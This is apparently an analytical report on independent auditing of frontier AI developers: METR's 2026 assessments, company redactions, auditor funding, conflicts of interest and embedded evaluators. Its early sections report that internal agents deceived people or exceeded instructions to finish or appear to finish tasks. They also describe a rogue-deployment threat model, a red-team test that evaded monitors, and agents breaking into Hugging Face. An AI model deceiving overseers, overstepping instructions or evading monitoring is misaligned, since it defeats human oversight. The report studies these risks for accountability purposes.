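METR's Frontier Risk Report was broader. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company on which confidential facts METR could disclose, and published a joint report in May.

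METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies it assessed could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on means came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. For motive, METR collected incidents, including some that the companies had reported only in private. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

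METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that a company could have found a large rogue deployment if it actively investigated, and could have shut it down with a determined effort, but expected this to become less certain within months.

The more reassuring half of that conclusion depended on information that only the companies could supply. METR thought that monitoring the models' reasoning would probably work, because the best models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. An evaluator with ordinary access can see that a model writes readable reasoning but cannot rule out that it does the important thinking elsewhere. METR had stronger evidence because the companies gave it information about the models' architecture and said they had not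 intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such statements need checking, since Anthropic's first answer in 2025 was mistaken, but a four-week assessment of four companies left little time for that.

METR also drew on a test in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic and acted as a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and planning a model would have had to write down. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

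Two months after the joint report appeared, agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, although this was not the kind of rogue deployment METR had described.

### The terms of the pilot

The four companies had no right to approve the joint report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits in response. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

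Any of the companies could also leave silently, for any reason, any time before approving the use of its information. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note to readers.

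METR openly says it accepted this because its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

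It is good practice for assessors to leave out claims they cannot defend, but it is harder for them to judge a claim's relevance fairly when they hope the company will invite them back. The main conclusion was uncomfortable for the companies, so their relationships with the assessors probably affected the details more than the overall result.

The lack of comparisons is a clearer drawback, because a reader cannot tell whether the weakest monitoring belonged to one company or to all four. The joint report is therefore useful to a legislator who wants to know whether the industry has a problem, but much less useful to a customer choosing a supplier. Shlegeris describes this as a trade-off, because a company has more to lose from sharing information if the assessor will use it to rank the company against its rivals. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

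### How quickly Anthropic is improving its models

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

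The most useful data included the date each model became available to most employees. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, outsiders see that progress four months late, and if the company never releases the model, they may not see it at all. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive permission to try them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

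Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The benchmark evidence came from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many scores into one. Since October 2025, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

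That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

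Bot Mutiny also relays METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Records of training runs helped METR narrow down the other causes, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. The interviews and polls were less conclusive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if an experiment takes an afternoon to prepare instead of two days, it may still have to wait for a long training run, and it may fail.

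### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

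This makes the main estimate difficult to check. Readers who have only the published benchmark analysis cannot rule out either a barely noticeable increase, to 1.1 times the old rate, or a dramatic one, to 2.9 times. The private evidence must have helped METR settle on "around twice", but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. This is close to what Shlegeris calls evidence-laundering, except that METR told readers what kinds of evidence were missing and how much they mattered.

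Much of that caution disappeared as the result spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the result was limited to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, kept the uncertainty but wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, less than a year away. Neither could examine the evidence needed to judge whether such an extrapolation is reasonable.

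Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, because someone who worries about AI progressing too quickly should not want to publish instructions for accelerating it. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

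METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private one.

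A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not concede that its models might have crossed the threshold by 15 July.

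### How the terms have changed

The agreements behind these assessments varied even within a single year.

| Subject | Published | What METR worked from | Companies' control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Check before publication; no changes made |
| Automated research, February report | May 2026 | Risk report, supplementary document, survey questions, written answers | General veto and right to redact; no redactions |
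| Internal agents at four companies | May 2026 | Internal models with raw reasoning; private information | No veto; could redact their own information or leave silently |
| High-stakes misalignment, August report | October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report only | Veto and right to redact; no redactions |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Right to redact non-public information; most of the key evidence removed |

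A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's feedback on the October review led only to small changes in wording and method and altered none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

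Anthropic redacted nothing when METR was mainly judging the company's own argument, but redacted a great deal when METR had weeks of internal data. This is understandable, since an assessor who sees more secrets may include more in a report that the company will want removed. As a result, deeper access can inform the assessor much more than the public.

Anthropic's newest arrangement, announced in October, goes further on access and publication. Six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, plus company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that they should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.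 METR can more easily achieve financial independence than operational independence, because its work requires Anthropic's cooperation.

### What voluntary participation leaves unseen

Nearly all the detailed findings here concern Anthropic, which has repeatedly let METR review its risk reports. The public therefore knows about Anthropic's flawed survey and its mistaken answer on training. Similar faults at a company that allows no such review would stay hidden, so counting published criticisms would make the more open company look worse.

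Assessors could try to correct for this by assuming the worst about anything a company refuses to show. Shlegeris points out that giving a best guess instead would reward companies for hiding bad information, but if assessors mark a company down for secrecy, its employees may know that the rating is wrong and dismiss the assessor. For example, the rating project AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. Brundage and colleagues favour an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. That would work better under a legal duty, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme.

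A body with a formal right to request scrutiny may not use that right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August Risk Report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections under its own agreements with the company.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would cover, at a minimum, how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents may do, and how well aligned its models are. The paper also recommends clear escalation rules, so that an assessor who finds something urgent knows whom to tell and does not have to wait for the next report.

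The reviews of 2026 were much slower than that. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date those doubts concerned. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days later.

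## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, yet it let the companies in its four-developer pilot leave silently because it needed their cooperation. Fees are the most familiar way for an auditor to depend on an auditee, but there are others, and a rule that deals with one often leaves the rest untouched:

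- Selection: a developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, or replace one it found too strict.
- Fees: the auditor may need the developer's money to pay its staff.
- Future access: an auditor whose report offends a developer may not get the next model to test.
- Careers and shareholdings: an evaluator may still own shares from an old job at the company, or hope for a new job there.
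- Social ties: evaluators and developers may be friends, partners or former colleagues.
- Publication: the developer may have the right to block, delay or cut the report.

A developer's choice of auditor can distort what the public learns even when every auditor is honest. Suppose five equally good firms each have an independent 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If someone else assigns the auditor, the developer gets a clean report 20% of the time. If the developer can get preliminary views from all five before hiring one, it can get a clean report whenever at least one firm misses the fault, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

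Critics call it evaluator shopping when AI companies choose their own evaluators. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposal for regulating frontier developers would counter this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Anthropic chose the evaluators for its current programme itself, which is understandable, since no body yet exists to assign them. The precedent from finance is discouraging. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning credit rating agencies to certain securities, but the commission never adopted one.

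Three of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists involved no company, so the Federation of American Scientists slightly overstates the problem when it complains that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But all three reports covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR partnered with the developer for every American model on the list.

### The Gujarat experiment

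The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state already required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, usually too little to cover proper measurements.

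The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other they made four changes:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, which was high enough to cover the work.
3. They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

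Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

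Some auditors in Gujarat worked under both systems during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, which changed who hired them and whether anyone would check their work. This matters for AI because people often defend the present arrangements by pointing to the integrity of the evaluators, who mostly do seem to care about safety.

The experiment does not show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the treated plants got the first three together and the fourth a year later. It therefore does not prove that a central fund is enough. Paying auditors from a central fund, while the company still chooses them and nobody checks their work, would make only one of the four changes.

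Differences between chimneys and AI models also make the reform harder to copy. A second technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again a few days later, but nobody can measure whether the risk of a catastrophe is "very low", and an auditor's mistake about it may not become clear for years, if ever. A lottery could work in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors. With six AI developers and a handful of qualified auditors, a lottery would keep producing the same pairs, and excluding auditors with conflicts of interest would leave even fewer possible pairs.

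The plants also could not refuse an audit, and the regulator that received the reports could punish them. Without similar consequences, more honest audits of AI companies might produce better reports without changing how the companies behave.

Back-checks would probably transfer best to AI audits. A second team could rerun a random sample of the auditor's tests, or reread a sample of the logs the auditor relied on, at a small fraction of the cost of another audit. An oversight body could also occasionally give auditors a model with a planted flaw, as researchers do in auditing games, to see who reports it. Because planted flaws differ from natural ones, this would catch careless auditors better than it would measure the skill of careful ones.

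### What Enron and the credit ratings add

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, slightly more than half of it for work other than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen saw signs of fraud and ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. They don't mention that Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of over $8 billion. The pressure to keep Enron as a client fell on the Houston office and on the partner who ran the account, for whom losing it would have been a disaster.

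Credit ratings come closer to a test of who pays. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Standard & Poor's was stricter while only Moody's charged issuers. The difference disappeared once both did. This is only one comparison of two firms, but it fits what happened later. The American commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

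### Ten per cent, fifteen per cent and six clients

Financial auditors have numerical rules about relying on one client for too much of their fees. Under their international code of ethics, if a listed company or other public interest entity supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client. Britain's stricter standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10% of its fees.

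These limits are hard to meet in a market with six customers. If an auditor works only for those six developers, at least one of them must supply a sixth (16.7%) or more of its income. The auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. With only six developers to serve, it would have to earn at least 10% of its income from other sources to meet the 15% limit, and at least 40% to meet the 10% limit.

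That assumes equal fees. Suppose an auditor earns $12 million a year, with $5 million from its largest client and $1.4 million from each of the other five. The largest client's share is 42%. To reduce that to 15% without losing the client, the auditor would need a total income of about $33 million, or $21 million more from other work. It could earn this by testing AI systems for hospitals or banks, but selling consulting to the same six developers would raise their shares again and add the conflict of interest that brought down Andersen.

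An evaluation contract is usually a tiny share of revenue for a large assurance or consulting firm, but that share can understate how much the firm depends on the client, as it did with Enron. A $5 million contract would be less than 0.01% of the annual revenue of Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators. In December 2025 the two companies also formed a business group to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, and Accenture stands to lose much more if that business fails than if the evaluation contract ends.

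METR would score zero on any of these tests. It states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens are payment in kind, though a fairly weak form of it, since some are used to test models that the developer wants tested. An evaluator could address this by publishing the tokens' value, at the developer's list price, as a share of its own budget.

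### Who could pay instead

Five kinds of payer are possible, and some evaluators already combine two or three of them.

| Payer | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | Income grows with demand for audits | The auditor can lose a client by being strict |
| A pooled industry fund | The fund | No company can reward or punish its own auditor with money | Companies may jointly influence the fund |
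| An insurer | The insurer, or the company from an approved list | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Insurers cannot easily price rare, enormous losses |
| The state | A public agency | The company cannot withhold payment | Budgets and priorities change with governments |
| Donors | The auditor offers, and the company agrees or refuses | No fee from any developer | Donors have interests too, and may stop giving |

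In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research defends charging the companies it evaluates. It generally asks for a fair market price because, it argues, evaluators deserve proper pay and the field should mature like larger, established industries. It refuses any fee that depends on the result and any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates. It also bars employees from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

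These rules deal with bribery better than with subtler pressure on the auditor. A fixed fee does not depend on the result of this year's evaluation, but whether the auditor is hired again next year might. Apollo describes its approach as suitable until the field is ready for something better. Its case for charging market prices is still fairly strong, because the cheap audits in Gujarat were worthless.

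Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. When they wrote, in July 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so the fund would have raised roughly $10 million to $50 million from each. Even $10 million is about ten times what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit at their second assurance level would cost. A fixed formula also prevents a company from cutting its contribution after a bad report.

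The fund would have a non-profit manager, rotate assessors who work with only one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene it and provide the initial money. Companies that share an interest in lenient assessments could then influence the rules, even if none could influence its own assessor. Civil society representatives would have a say in the plan, but their influence would depend on how many votes they got.

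Insurers have the most attractive motive, since they pay when an auditor is wrong. Koivula and Tlaie draw on the history of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Boilers explode one at a time and often enough for an insurer to estimate the risk, but a failure in a frontier model could affect customers all over the world at once. Koivula and Tlaie accept that insurance would work only if the law made developers liable for the harm, and even then an insurer would have little reason to care about damage beyond the limit of its policy.

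Donations let an auditor work without a fee from the client, but they raise questions about the donors' interests. The post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) traced the funding of many evaluation groups to effective altruism, a movement that funds work on existential risks. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part in it. These investments are not evidence that anyone has tried to influence a METR report, and an investor who worries about AI may well want to hear bad news early. But a financial auditor whose backers owned part of a client would at least have to disclose it.

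METR bars donations from employees of frontier companies. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. So when the institute gave METR the transcripts of its July incident for a separate review, it was helping to fund its own reviewer. The field is so small that almost any arrangement will involve similar ties, so combining several sources of money is probably safer than looking for one without them.

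### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

Evaluators have tried to write their own standards. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The research group Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist in *Governance*.

A year later, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objected to five of the standard's terms on independence. He illustrates the problem with an invented example in which Andy and his sister start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group that their father's charity pays for. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy also worries that an unfavorable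 report would mean no more evaluations, so he writes a favorable one.

The first term concerns employment. AEF-1 checks whether evaluators work for the company, but Bak-Coleman finds that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The omission of pending offers seems the most serious, because an offer made during an evaluation is an immediate inducement and is easy to define. In accounting, American law already makes audit team members wait a year before taking certain senior financial posts at the client. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for people who move from developers to auditors and for those who move from auditors to developers.

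A two-year waiting period for everyone could leave an evaluator with few people who know where to look. Most people who know how a company trains a frontier model learned it by working at one, and Bak-Coleman's own examples of the revolving door show how common moves between these companies and evaluators are. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups he discusses, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. An evaluator would lose less expertise if former employees could explain how a company's systems work while someone else wrote the conclusion about the company.

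AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose whether a competitor of the audited company owns part of them, but it does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Such dependence would bias a report against the audited company rather than in its favor. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI, for example, would have a reason to be too hard on Anthropic, and Anthropic could reasonably refuse to give it access.

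Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard for being too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and for letting an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Stricter drafting could fix both problems by defining close relatives and partners, as accountants' rules do, and by asking any donor who supplies more than a set share of the budget to declare large holdings. Friendship is harder to define, especially in a field whose members often live in the same few neighbourhoods.

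Bak-Coleman's remaining objection, that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access, is right, but no standard for evaluators could, because the developer controls access. A contract could help by guaranteeing the evaluator access to the next three models regardless of what it wrote about the first. A law that let a regulator decide which evaluators get access would help more.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later rules for evaluators who work inside companies are stricter in some respects. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatures, rules out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, which would also exclude a competitor's subsidiary. It says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with those companies and should accept no payment "or other reward" that depends on their findings.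 A job offer or a return invitation could count as a reward, but it would be very difficult to prove that it depended on a finding.

The letter also calls for several evaluation groups in each company to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This may be the most useful condition, because it does not require any evaluator to be free of conflicts of interest. If one group has friends at the company and another has none, readers can see whether the two reach different conclusions. The condition would be hard to meet, though, since the same few organisations would have to staff several teams at once.

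What Anthropic has done seems to conflict with two of the letter's conditions. The letter calls for full editorial control, but Anthropic keeps a right to redact. Accenture would also not qualify unless its partnership to sell Claude counts as insignificant.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The letter responded to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive had published six days earlier. Amodei argued that companies should slow improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and that outsiders would have to confirm they were doing so. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed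 to this immediately, without waiting for other companies.

Amodei's reason was that, although Anthropic's risk reports and system cards already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators address this directly because they can find what a report has left out. Anthropic's mistaken answer to METR about its training in 2025 is the kind of error that someone with access to the training records could have caught without relying on the company's word.

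Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the new access as permanent. It has no end date, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and can withdraw it. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too little independence. As evidence of the lack of independence, the post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In accounting, auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step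 aside.

Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, expects embedding to make this worse. He told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays "really become part of the company", and then find it difficult to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

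The banking precedent supports them more than it supports Amodei. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine its supervision of the large banks. In 2009 he reported that supervisors deferred too readily to the banks where they worked, and one person he interviewed had seen the capture set in within three weeks. The supervisors deferred even though they were public officials with legal powers and the banks could not dismiss them.

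However, auditors probably can't have the months of access to people that Chiodo wants without getting to know them, so the choice is how to limit the harm to the auditors' independence. The American nuclear regulator limits its resident inspectors to seven years at a power plant. One year might be long enough for AI, where a model generation lasts months. An evaluator could also have some of its staff gather facts inside the company and others, who have never met the company's staff, judge what those facts show. The second group would lose some understanding, but friendships with the company's staff wouldn't affect its judgment.

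METR's critical reviews of Anthropic in May and November give some reason to doubt that Anthropic has already captured METR. But METR did most of that work before the embedding had lasted long enough to matter, and outsiders cannot see the criticisms it decided to leave out.

When it announced METR's access in October, Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. Hugging Face would bring the perspective of a victim of such failures, but it also hosts models commercially and might compete or trade with the companies it assessed. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

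*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements that a law on frontier AI should contain. A legal requirement would answer the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, but it would not address the social objection.

### Who may cut what

Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic gave up the right to stop a report but can still require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings. News reports gave different impressions of who controls the text. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not silence the evaluators, while EconoTimes stressed its power to require redactions.

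In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but promised that it would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to hold things back in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

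Chiodo's position is too strict for some material. If an evaluator finds a way past a filter, publishing the method before the company repairs the filter would help attackers. Edwards' objection is harder to answer, because the permitted grounds for removing material overlap with the forbidden one. If an evaluator found that Anthropic's monitoring misses 30% of a certain kind of attack, the finding would be both embarrassing and sensitive for security. The company could honestly remove it for security reasons, and nobody could prove that embarrassment had played no part.

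"Proprietary" is the broadest of the three grounds, because almost everything inside a company belongs to the company. A rule against cutting unfavourable findings has no effect in a case like METR's November assessment, because the company does not have to say whether the evidence it removed was favourable.

METR has secured a more effective protection in its newer terms, which allow it to disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. Readers can then at least lower their confidence in the affected findings.

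Contracts could also let the evaluator state, without revealing any secrets, the reason the company gave for each cut, whether the evaluator agreed, and whether the missing passage made the company look better or worse. In the monitoring example, the evaluator might then report publicly that the system misses "a substantial share" of one class of attack, without naming the class or giving the figure. Someone other than the company, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, should settle disputes. Passages cut for security should be restored once the company has fixed the weakness.

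The complete text should also reach somebody who can act on it. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while giving the public a summary. They would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This is sensible, but the two can be hard to separate. For example, a company that supplies new facts about its monitoring may legitimately change an auditor's conclusion that the monitoring was inadequate. An evaluator can let readers judge such changes by publishing its first version alongside the final one, as METR did with its reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

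### What readers need to be told

Many of these dependencies will remain whatever the rules, so a reader needs to know about them. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, set out what a report should disclose, drawing on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. An audit card is a structured statement of the circumstances of an audit, which can stand alone or form part of a longer report. It has six features:

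- Who the auditors are, including their expertise and background. An organisation can combine the details of its staff to protect their privacy.
- What they evaluated, for what purpose, and what change would make the result out of date.
- How they evaluated it, and why a given score should count as evidence for the conclusion.
- What access and resources they had, such as whether the safeguards were on and how much time, money and computing power was available.
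- The integrity of the process, which covers how someone chose the auditors, who paid them and what incentives they had.
- How others reviewed the work, and how a reader can ask for a correction.

Three principles apply to all six. Auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations of what they did.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. For each feature and principle, a report got two points for a full account, one for a minimal account and none for leaving it out. They judged only how much a report disclosed, so an auditor who admitted that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why would get full marks for review.

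| What the report should disclose | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

The reports scored lowest on the facts readers need to judge independence. Seventeen of the 20 disclosed nothing about the auditor's selection or payment, and the three that gave a minimal account were developers' papers about their own models. Every report in the sample from an outside evaluator, including METR, Apollo and the British institute, scored zero on this. The sample is small, and the two or three people scoring it could have been off by a point on some reports, but such errors are unlikely to explain so many zeros. Only three reports described the auditors' backgrounds.

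Practice has improved since then. METR's November assessment of Anthropic disclosed the terms of payment and Anthropic's rights over the text, which would clearly score above zero for integrity. In most reports, it is harder to find out how the developer chose the evaluator over others, or what the evaluator would lose if the company did not invite it back. ISED, Canada's industry department, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators share as much as they can by default, so that readers can judge the quality and limits of an evaluation.

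An auditor could supply the missing information in one paragraph. In a hypothetical example, the paragraph could state that the developer chose the firm from three candidates after seeing a proposed method from each. The developer paid a fee of $900,000, or 11% of the firm's income, and supplied tokens worth $200,000 at list price. Two of the nine staff used to work for the developer, and one of them still owned shares and took no part in the audit. The developer could remove trade secrets but could not block the report. It removed four passages, one of which weakened the firm's main conclusion. The firm and the developer were still negotiating next year's contract when the firm signed the report.

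Auditors would rather not disclose a conflict of interest, and readers may find it hard to judge how much a disclosed conflict should matter. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to reveal this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Auditors with a reputation to protect may behave better than students in a laboratory. But the experiment is a good reason to forbid the worst conflicts, such as a job offer in the middle of an evaluation, and to rely on disclosure only for those that a small field cannot avoid.

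## What audit mandates have produced and what the new ones require

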